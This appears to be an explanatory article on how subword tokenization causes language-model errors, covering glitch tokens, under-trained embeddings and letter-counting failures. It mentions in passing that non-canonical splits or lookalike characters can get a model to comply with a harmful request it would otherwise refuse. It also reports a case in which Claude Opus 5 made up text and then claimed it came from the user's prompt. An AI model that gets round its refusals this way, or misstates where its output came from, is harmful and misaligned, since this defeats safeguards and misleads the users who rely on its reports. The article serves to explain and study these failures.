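# Failures caused by subword tokenization in language models, and why they go unnoticed

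## What does a language model read instead of letters?

A language model is a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next. It receives the text as a series of numbers instead of letters. Another program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, finds each token in a fixed list (the vocabulary) and passes the token's number to the model. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. The method is usually called subword tokenization because a large share of the vocabulary entries are pieces of words. When the model writes, the tokenizer turns the model's output numbers back into text, so the user sees ordinary text in both the input and the output.

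Tokenization usually works well enough to go unnoticed. But some language model errors begin at this step, before the model has computed anything, and they look like ordinary mistakes of knowledge or reasoning. Telling them apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how the tokenizer converts text into the model's input.

### Characters, bytes and the first cut

A computer stores the sentence "The tokenizer rocks.", an example from Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens*, as a row of characters. Each character has its own number in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems. Capital H is 72, for instance, and the exclamation mark is 33. Version 18.0 of the standard has 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026).

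For storage and transmission, software turns these numbers into bytes, and a byte can hold only the values 0 to 255. The most common scheme on the web is UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, so the 20 characters of the sample sentence take 20 bytes. The Polish letter ś takes two (C5 and 9B in hexadecimal). The Unicode Consortium's *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM* stresses that a given row of characters always converts to the same bytes, which always convert back to the same characters.

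Next, a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text) splits the input coarsely into pretokens, which are roughly words, numbers, punctuation marks and runs of spaces (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026, *Faster Superword Tokenization*). Starting from the left, the software takes the longest stretch that fits the pattern, then repeats this on the rest. The space between two words goes with the second word, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) also describes. The sample becomes "The", " tokenizer", " rocks" and ".", where the second and third pieces begin with a space.

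In most tokenizers no token may cross a pretoken boundary, so "New York" can never become one token, however common it is, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*. The pattern for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the one for the multilingual model BLOOM leaves the word whole. GPT-4's pattern groups digits in threes from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Meta's Llama 3.1 likewise splits "1000000" into "100", "000" and "0", whereas people group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000.

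The boundary can also do damage that no later step repairs. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) gives the case of the word "Nepali" in its own script. It has six characters, and three of them are vowel signs, which Unicode classes as marks and not as letters. A pattern that accepts only letters breaks the word into six pretokens; a pattern that accepts letters and marks keeps it in one. Every later step joins units inside a pretoken and never across two, so for any text *s* the number of tokens is at least the number of pretokens:

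|T(s)| ≥ |P(s)|

More Nepali text in the tokenizer's training sample cannot push the count below that floor. (A few recent tokenizers do relax the boundary. The one in *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a current model, has a second training stage in which a token may span several words.)

### Merging pairs

Tokenizers usually split each pretoken with byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It began in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on running tokenizers on graphics chips, describes it as still the most widely used method in modern language models. One alternative is WordPiece, which the BERT family of models uses. It splits new text without a list of merges, working from left to right and taking the longest piece in its vocabulary each time.

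To build a BPE vocabulary, a developer starts with a sample of text whose words are split into single units, which were characters in the 2015 paper and are bytes in most current systems. A program counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, adds the joined unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. Each of these steps is a merge rule. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

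Sennrich and colleagues include a toy corpus small enough to do by hand: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (They also add an end-of-word mark, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) The pair e-s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s-t occurs in the same two words and also scores 9. Then come w-e with 8, from "newest" and "lower", and l-o and o-w with 7 each. Suppose that in a tie the pair that stands earlier in the word wins. Four merges then go like this:

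| Merge | Pair joined | Count | low (5) | lower (2) | newest (6) | widest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

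The pair w-e starts with the second-highest count, 8, but never merges. The first merge joins the second "e" of "newest" to the "s" after it, which leaves w-e only in the two copies of "lower" and reduces its count to 2. Early merges therefore determine which later ones remain possible. BPE merges pairs by frequency, without using any information about roots or endings, so it produced the English suffix "est" only as a by-product of counting.

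The vocabulary now holds the ten letters of the corpus and four longer units. If we number them in order of appearance, l is 0, o is 1, w is 2, e is 3, r is 4, n is 5, s is 6, t is 7, i is 8, d is 9, es is 10, est is 11, lo is 12 and low is 13.

Now encode "lowest", a word the corpus does not contain. The tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merge rules in the order in which it learned them:

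- l o w e s t
- l o w es t (rule 1)
- l o w est (rule 2)
- lo w est (rule 3)
- low est (rule 4)

The result is low + est, or 13, 11. If both ties had gone the other way, the vocabulary would contain "st" and "ow" instead of "es" and "lo", but "lowest" would still become low + est.

Those two numbers are the model's whole input, and they contain none of the six letters the person typed. The number 13 is a label, like the number on a locker, and nothing about it shows that the chunk has three letters or ends in w. The model can connect 13 with the spelling l-o-w only through training.

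### From numbers to embeddings

Real vocabularies work the same way, with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Anthropic's illustration splits the sample sentence into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of language-model software, gives an example with actual numbers in its guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). The tokenizer of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, turns "Hello world" into 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for " world" with its leading space.

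The size of a token's number has no meaning, and tokens 9906 and 9907 may have nothing in common beyond being adjacent in the vocabulary list. The model therefore first replaces each number with an embedding, a long list of learned values that represents the token in all later computation. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, commonly with 4,096 values per row in models whose weights are public. Training adjusts these values until tokens with similar uses, such as "cat" and "kitten", have similar embeddings.

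### One text, many splits

Small changes to a text can change its tokens a great deal. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page for paying developers, warns that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it may all be tokenized differently. In the toy vocabulary, swapping two letters of "lowest" gives the typo "lowset". The rules for "lo" and "low" still apply, but no rule covers "s", "e" and "t" in that order, so the input becomes low, s, e, t, or 13, 6, 3, 7. A human reader sees one typo, but the model's input has gone from two numbers to four, and only the first is the same.

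A capital letter has a similar effect. The toy vocabulary has no capital L, so it cannot represent "Lowest". If L were added as a single unit, the rule that joins l and o would still not apply to L and o, and the word would be split into L, o, w, est.

The same text can also correspond to many token sequences. The toy vocabulary allows "lowest" to be split into low + est, lo + w + est, low + es + t, or six single letters, among others. There are nine tokenizations in all, because "low" and "est" can each be composed in three ways and no token spans the w and the e. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a tokenization of a string *x* under a vocabulary *V* as any sequence of entries from *V* that spells *x* when joined end to end. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. The word "Tokens" has 52 under the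 vocabulary of Llama 2, and the paper's abstract has more than 10^267.

The tokenizer normally produces only one of these sequences, because it applies the same rules in the same order every time. That sequence is the canonical tokenization. For "Tokens" in Llama 2, it is Tok + ens. Any other sequence that decodes to exactly the same text, such as Tok + en + s, is a non-canonical tokenization. UTF-8 differs in that a string of characters has only one byte sequence. Someone who types into a chat window gets the canonical tokenization, but a programmer who runs the model directly can feed it any of the others, and the text on the screen will look the same.

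### Tokens that stand for no text

Some vocabulary entries, called control tokens, do not come from merges. Designers reserve them to mark structure. The simplest mark where a text begins and ends. In an illustration from Hugging Face, the software puts a 1 before 9906 and 1917 and a 2 after them. Chat systems need more control tokens because the model receives a conversation as one long row of numbers, and something has to show who wrote which part. The software therefore applies a template, which puts an opening marker and the name of the role (user or assistant) before each message and a closing marker after it. The row ends with the opening of an assistant turn, which the model continues. OpenAI's token count for a complete request includes such formatting tokens, so it can exceed the count for the typed text.

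What a model does with such a row depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so given a question, it may produce an answer or another question, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with responses, so it replies to the request. This difference affects how each handles an unusual token sequence, since one continues it and the other answers it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two on such sequences in *Broken Tokens?*.

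### Why anyone uses subwords

Reading letters makes sequences longer, though it might seem simpler. The sample sentence is 20 units as characters, 4 as whole words and 5 as subwords, and a model does more computation when there are more units. Sennrich and colleagues add that longer sequences increase the distance over which a network has to carry information.

Whole words have the opposite problem, because a fixed list can't include them all. The translation systems of 2015 typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while German can keep forming new compounds (the paper's example is the word for a sewage treatment plant). The system treated any word outside its vocabulary as unknown, and had to look it up in a dictionary or copy it unchanged. Subword tokenization keeps common words whole and builds rare ones from smaller pieces.

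A vocabulary that contains all 256 byte values can encode any text, including scripts and symbols that never occurred in the sample used to build it. Tokenizers without this fallback fail on some characters. For example, the tokenizer for T5, a Google model, cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages require. Byte-level models read raw bytes with no learned subword vocabulary, which makes their input longer.

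### The tokenizer comes first

Developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text and freeze it before training the model, because the embedding table needs a row for each vocabulary entry. After training, the model is, in Anthropic's words, "locked to a tokenizer". It has learned meanings for particular numbers, and a different numbering would match those meanings to the wrong pieces of text.

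A tokenizer and the model that uses it can be trained on different text. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) report a broad consensus that both should be trained on the same text, but they note that developers often reuse an existing tokenizer instead of training a new one. GPT-3 and Meta's OPT use GPT-2's tokenizer, Llama 2 and Mistral use the first Llama's, and Llama 3's is based on GPT-4's. Developers rarely document their reasons, but Lotz and colleagues suspect that the cost of designing and testing a new tokenizer explains much of this reuse.

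A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on the sample of text it was built from. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, a tokenizer built on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built on carefully edited prose. If a developer then uses the web tokenizer to train a model on the edited prose, the token keeps its number and its row in the embedding table, but the model learns almost nothing about it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model respond in a way that does not fit its input, to this disconnect between building the tokenizer and training the model.

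Glitch tokens can make a model evade a request to repeat a word or give an unrelated reply. A model may miscount the letters in a word it has just used correctly. A non-canonical split of the same text may also change its answer. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one, or adding an invisible character, changes the tokens the model receives, though the text looks normal to a person. A model that refuses a harmful request in its usual tokens may comply when the same words are split differently.

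## Why do some vocabulary entries make a model malfunction?

### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident in early 2023, while developing a way to find prompts that lead a language model to a chosen output. As one step, they sorted the embeddings of GPT's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), their post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the same few strings kept coming up, whatever the rest of the cluster was about. These strings included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", both with a leading space, and "cloneembedreportprint".

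Many of these embeddings lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The two researchers had first supposed, wrongly, that the embeddings were unusually short. A web search found little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions gave stranger replies to the same request, including claims that it had not heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and "You're a jerk." Its answers also changed from run to run at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

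They then made the same kind of request for every token in the vocabulary. Two rounds of filtering left 374 that the models could not repeat, which the researchers divided into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. ChatGPT repeated the confused token "bsite" as "website", for example, and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It had evidently learned which words those fragments belong to and was completing them, but it showed no sign of having learned anything about " SolidGoldMagikarp". By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the older models still malfunctioned.

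The post also offers what it calls a partial explanation. Many of the strings seem to come from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Such text may have been in the web scrape used to build the tokenizer but missing from the more carefully chosen text that OpenAI trained the models on. Later that year, GPT-4 still misread one of the strings, " davidjl", as "jndl" or "JDL". Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that it comes from the username davidjl123, whose owner had made 163,477 posts to a Reddit forum for counting.

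### How an entry goes untrained

A username can win a place in a vocabulary because BPE looks only at frequency. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, reduce the process to a threshold. If *C* is the text sample and *V* the vocabulary, then a string *t* becomes a token when

freq_C(t) ≥ θ,

where the cut-off θ depends on the size of the vocabulary. (This is an idealization, since each merge changes the counts for later ones.) Common words clear the threshold many times over. A rare string may clear it only because one source repeats it endlessly.

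The text sample used to build the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open family of coding models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of the odd entries to their sources. Several long tokens of mock Latin came from a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens for varieties of Swiss German came from one source file of Wordle solutions, sorted by dialect.

Suppose that such a string then never occurs in the model's training text. Besides the table of embeddings for its input, a model usually has an output table, which serves to score every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. Training adjusts an input row only when its token is in the input. The one other influence on an absent token's row is weight decay, a routine that shrinks a model's values slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay λ, the row after *n* steps is

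e_n = (1 − ηλ)^n · e_0.

For example, with a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the random starting values e_0 shrink to about 5% of their original size after 100,000 steps. If the developer exempts embeddings from decay, the starting values don't change. In both cases, the embedding contains no information about the string.

Training does change the output row of a token that is absent from the training data. Each step changes row *i* by −η(p_i − y_i)h, where η is the learning rate, *h* is the model's internal state at that point, p_i is the probability the model gave to token *i*, and y_i is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from the current state. Land and Bartolo point out that all untrained tokens receive similar updates, so their rows end up pointing the same way, which lets the model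 give them all low probability together.

A model asked to repeat such a token therefore fails, both because it can't tell what the string is and because it has learned never to write it. This may be why some of the GPT-3 replies, such as "I can't hear you", read as if the string were missing from the request.

Comparisons between models with the same vocabulary support this account. Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to select the 2% of each vocabulary that seemed most likely to be under-trained. They then prompted the model with many examples of a token repeating, and counted the token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

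| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 |

Whether a vocabulary entry is bad depends on the model that uses it. GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset, and almost no bad entries resulted. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained on other text, and got far more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed bad entry in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI made the vocabulary. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the state of a token's embedding closely tracks how often the token occurs in that text, from the rarest entries to the most common.

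### One missing space

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that any user might run into. A model describes an icon library, the relevant answer, when the input is "fort awesome", but it describes a game about building forts when the input is "fortawesome".

With the space between "fort" and "awesome", the tokenizer produces ordinary tokens that appear in a great many training sentences. Without it, the merge rules join the letters into one long token with its own embedding row, while what the model learned about "fort" and "awesome" is stored in other rows. The long token's row reflects only what the model learned from text containing that exact token. The model seems to have learned a little from that text, since its wrong answer is still about forts.

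In an older case, the token seems to have meant little or nothing to the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "The Nitrome", which contains the tokens "Nit" and "rome", and got a sensible reply about a game studio. When they removed the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry.

In both pairs the text changes along with the tokens, so the pairs alone can't rule out that the model reads the joined spelling as a different name. Tang and colleagues ruled this out for their example by keeping the text as "fortawesome" and replacing its single token with smaller tokens that spell the same thing. The model then identified the icon library again, which shows that it had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it from the single token.

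### Where the bad entries come from

Junk from scraped websites is the most obvious source of useless entries, but BPE also produces them from good text. Two of the four merged units in the toy vocabulary above, "es" and "lo", are examples. Once "est" and "low" exist, no word in the sample uses the shorter units as tokens, but they remain in the vocabulary because BPE never deletes intermediate steps. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is left over from building " TheNitromeFan". Llama 2 has " gepublic", left over from " gepubliceerd", Dutch for "published". These fragments appear as tokens only when someone writes the beginning of the string without its usual ending, which is rare in training but quite possible in use.

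Other entries represent the 13 of 256 byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses. A vocabulary that includes every byte therefore has 13 rows that are never trained on valid text. Land and Bartolo use them as a convenient reference for what untrained rows look like.

Some tokenizers have the reverse defect, a vocabulary that lacks entries for some bytes. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes three such tokenizers built from English text alone. The training software added only the byte values it found in the sample, so these tokenizers, like T5's, cannot represent every character. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one byte, which no currently defined character uses. If that byte does appear in a text, the software replaces it with the end-of-document marker.

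Some entries are unreachable, meaning that no text produces them. Land and Bartolo looked for these by turning each entry into text, tokenizing that text and checking whether they got the same entry back. Cohere had manually added over 1,400 emoji to the vocabulary of its Command R models, and all of them failed this test. Stability AI used GPT-4's tokenizer for StableLM2 but added a rule that splits numbers into single digits, which made all the inherited entries for longer numbers unreachable. An unreachable entry wastes a row of the embedding matrix but does little other harm, since users can't trigger it by typing.

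The entries left over from scraped text differ because people can type them, or paste them in without noticing. Google's Gemma vocabulary has the words for "stock photos" in several languages. Yi, a Chinese-English model, has "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because some program converted the line-break code "\n" to the letter n. The tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o includes phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. In Command R, a few entries combine the English flag with invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced them to a widely available program that converts Wikipedia's flag images to emoji, so other developers who use it may have the same entries in their vocabularies.

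Using a large vocabulary or reusing one from another model makes the problem worse. Alibaba extended GPT-4's vocabulary to about 150,000 entries for Qwen1.5. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 2,450 of the 2,966 suspect entries tested proved to be under-trained.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

A tokenizer that merges bytes can also split a character across two tokens. BPE can learn a token that ends in C5, the first byte of the Polish letter ś, which leaves the second byte, 9B, to the next token. The first token then can't be fully decoded on its own, because C5 also begins dozens of other letters.

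Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, hypothesised that models rely almost entirely on neighbouring tokens to interpret incomplete tokens, so an unfamiliar neighbour would mislead them. They tested this with "improbable bigrams", pairs of incomplete tokens that would hardly ever occur together in ordinary writing. Models were very prone to garbling the resulting phrases. Failures were much rarer when the same phrases were tokenized differently, falling by 90% for Llama 3.1, so the phrases themselves were not the main problem. This extends the under-training explanation to combinations of tokens, which can be unfamiliar to a model in ways that counting each token separately would not reveal.

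Designers can't simply delete the incomplete tokens. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level vocabulary smaller than the whole of Unicode either leaves some characters without a representation or lets the model write invalid UTF-8, which may break software that expects valid text.

### How many entries are bad?

The highest published figures for glitch tokens are in Tang and colleagues' census of October 2026. They asked each of ten open models to repeat every entry in the model's vocabulary, spell it out and count its characters. An entry counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B, an older model with a small vocabulary, and the ten models had 265,098 in total.

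Spelling and counting are hard for a language model even with words that are common in its training data, for reasons the next section explains, so this result doesn't show that one entry in seven is defective. The three tasks go back to Li and colleagues, and some of their own examples show the problem. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y, although the word almost certainly wasn't rare in its training data. They also list GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a symptom. They found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all the tokens in three widely used sets of instructions and chats. Entries that common can't, for the most part, have been rare in training.

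For the census, Tang and colleagues also turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and cut off every reply at 64 tokens. These strict conditions gave a model little room to spell out a string step by step, even if it could have done so.

Their appendix allows a partial correction, since it repeats the count under narrower definitions. The percentages here are shares of the whole vocabulary.

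| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
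| Mistral-7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Across all ten models, 45% of the supposed glitch tokens pass the repetition test. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary. The smaller one fails to repeat only 8% more entries than the larger, but it fails 34% more on the three tasks together. Much of the difference between them must therefore come from how well each model spells and counts. The two Llama models show the same pattern, but more weakly.

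Even the figures in the repetition column are far above the earlier estimate by Land and Bartolo, who typically found that 0.1–1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's, they confirmed 556 such entries, or 0.4%, while the table lists 11,733 for Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of entries, but that explains little of the gap, because testing all the ordinary entries of OLMo raised that model's total only to 191.

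The studies differ mainly in what they count as failure. Tang and colleagues make a plain request and require an exact match, so a model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails. Land and Bartolo show the model the string repeatedly and count only the cases in which it still gives the token almost no probability. They also leave out incomplete UTF-8 tokens, which the census includes. They acknowledge that some tokens their test misses can still cause errors, so their figure is best read as a lower bound.

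Tang and colleagues answer the objection about counting by arguing that, since more than 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, a failure must depend largely on the particular token. That is reasonable, but a token can be hard to count because it is long or full of punctuation, even when it has had enough training.

Their better evidence comes from more practical tasks. They sampled 2,000 of the glitch tokens in each of five models and put them into questions about named things, sentences to copy and pieces of code. When they replaced each token with smaller pieces, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. So the broad category contains many entries that interfere with ordinary tasks, well beyond the worst 1%. But this doesn't establish that under-training is the cause, because smaller pieces would make almost any string easier to copy.

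The census therefore seems sound as a count of entries that a model handles unreliably, but much too high as a count of untrained ones. The better estimate for untrained entries is still under 1% in most models, although nobody has yet published a comparison that applies Land and Bartolo's stricter test to the ten models in the census.

 That estimate also rests on models from 2024 and earlier.

### Glitch tokens in recent models

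*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper on tokenizer design, criticizes developers for seldom identifying under-trained tokens. Outsiders can rarely identify these tokens in closed models because the embeddings are secret. OpenAI made an exception possible for GPT-4o in 2025 by releasing the weights of gpt-oss, whose vocabulary of 201,088 entries extends GPT-4o's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card.

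*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the open model to look for weak points in GPT-5, which has the same basic vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". As with the forts, the model had learned some of the word's meaning but did not reproduce the word itself.

The embeddings of gpt-oss fit the standard account only in part. About 936 of them, just under 0.5% of the vocabulary, are very short, as weight decay should make the embeddings of tokens that never occur in training. Nearly all of these are reserved control tokens or unused bytes, which nobody types. But the spam phrases and other odd tokens have unusually long embeddings. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked OpenAI's models to translate each one and name its language. The models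 recognized some and failed on many others, while Claude 4, which he used as a control, was always right. If the failed tokens had been absent from training, weight decay should have shortened their embeddings too, and Finke has no firm explanation for why it did not. A commenter on the post adds that many things affect an embedding's length, and that the reasoning assumes a form of weight decay and separate input and output tables, neither of which the post establishes.

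For the models of 2026, the evidence is good where the weights are public. The census covers Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and each model fails to repeat thousands of its vocabulary entries. The evidence is thinner for closed models. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing a user's bug report for GPT-6 and a forum post for Claude Opus 5. The bug report describes an endless repetition loop, which can have many causes besides a bad token.

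### The "Opus 5 glitch text"

The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different problem. When a short message referred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to text below, but no text was attached, the model responded with what looked like another person's message, sometimes an intimate one. Hruss first thought that the model was leaking other users' prompts, but later concluded that it was behaving like a base model, treating the message as an unfinished prompt and writing the missing part. When Hruss asked where the text had come from, Claude consistently answered that it had been in the user's own prompt.

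Others had mixed success reproducing this. One person got the behaviour about 70% of the time after changing the punctuation. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website, then succeeded through the API. Some believed that Anthropic had already patched the site. One commenter attributed the behaviour to "role perception", meaning that the model fails to distinguish between writing as the user and writing as the assistant.

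The message consists of common words that the model plainly understands. When Hruss asked it to look at a proof or a story below, it supplied a proof or a story to match. The behaviour persists when the wording changes and depends on the meaning of the request. With "Fortawesome", by contrast, a single space restores the right answer without changing the meaning. Punctuation does affect the behaviour, so particular tokens may contribute, but nobody in the discussion identified a vocabulary entry that the model could not read. The glitch-token label is still understandable, because strange output first drew attention to such tokens.

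## Why can a model that writes well miscount the letters in a word?

Models can miscount the letters even in words they routinely use correctly, so a wrong count doesn't prove that a word contains a glitch token. The best-known example is "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces a chat from August 2024 in which ChatGPT said the word has two r's. The user spelled it out and counted three. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" and that there were still only two.

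The usual explanation is that the model never receives the letters. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, illustrates this with the split st + raw + berry, but doubts the explanation because "strawberry" is so common that any model must be familiar with its tokens. However, a model can learn how a token is used without learning how it is spelled. For example, sentences about jam can teach it what "berry" means without listing the word's letters.

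Tokens also don't make exact counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of times a letter *a* occurs in a text *x* is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens t_1 to t_n:

#_a(x) = #_a(t_1) + #_a(t_2) + … + #_a(t_n)

Because its vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle learn how many times each letter occurs in each token, then add the counts for the tokens in a word. If "strawberry" is split into "st", "raw" and "berry", for example, the counts for r are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

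To count the letters in a word, a model needs the spelling of each token, or at least its letter counts. It must then add the counts correctly and give the total as its answer. A failure in spelling, counting or reporting can produce the same wrong number, so the number alone isn't enough to identify which one failed.

### Spelling

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested spelling by itself. They took tokens of at least five lowercase letters from the vocabularies of four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They gave each model three worked examples, then asked it to write each token's letters with spaces between them. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, but Amber-6.7B only 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70% at the fifth.

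A token's spelling never changes, so its embedding would be the natural place to store it. Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the spelling is there by training probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal numbers, in this case the letter at a given position. If it succeeds on tokens it was not trained on, the numbers must contain information about that letter.

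The probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies, but did worse with each letter after it. The researchers then applied probes to the model's layers, the successive stages of computation between the embeddings and the output. In the later layers, the probes could identify almost every letter. This is partly expected, because by then the model is about to write the letter. But in LLaMA3-8B the sharp improvement came a little before the middle of the network, which suggests that the model reconstructs much of a token's spelling while answering.

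Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found somewhat more spelling information in the embeddings. They placed words in a sentence that contained no question about them and applied simpler probes to 16 open models. In every model, the probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letter from its own tokens, and about 70% of this information was already in the embedding. The test used new words but not necessarily new tokens, so a probe may sometimes have recognized a familiar ending instead of reading its last letter. The probes could not read a word's length from its tokens. Length became readable only where the model was about to answer a question about it. So a model can have a lot of information about a word's letters without having stored how many there are.

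The best evidence that tokens cause spelling errors comes from comparing subword models with byte-level ones, which receive every letter separately. *Byte Language Models* (2026) tests five of each on CUTE, a set of character tasks. The table gives the range of scores.

| Task | Subword models | Byte-level models |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 51.7–81.8% | 99.8–100% |
| Spell a random string | 99.0–99.8% | 99.0–100% |
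| Decide whether a word contains a given letter | 67.2–78.6% | 99.2–100% |

The subword models spell random strings almost perfectly but fail on many real words. Few long vocabulary entries match a random string, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces, and the model has little spelling to recall. If the models were generally unable to spell, they would fail on random strings too.

Deciding whether a word contains a letter means distinguishing a count of zero from a count of one or more, and the subword models get this wrong 21–33% of the time. CUTE has no counting task, so we can't infer from these results how much better byte-level models would be at counting the r's in "strawberry".

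### Counting

The largest test of letter counting is CharBench, from Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*. They gave seven models questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply with a number and nothing else. Average accuracy was 50.3%, but that figure combines four tasks:

| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count the occurrences of a letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
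| Count the different letters in a word | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the position of a letter's last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" question belongs to the easiest of the four. The models tested are also old by now, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 among the newest.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated how accuracy correlated with various properties of the word. For counting a letter's occurrences, the average correlation was −0.307 with the true count, −0.209 with the word's length and only −0.048 with its number of tokens. (Zero means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect negative one.) For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was 0.009. A letter that occurs four times is therefore harder to count than one that occurs once, and the number of tokens makes little difference. The models tended to count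 too few, and different models missed different words.

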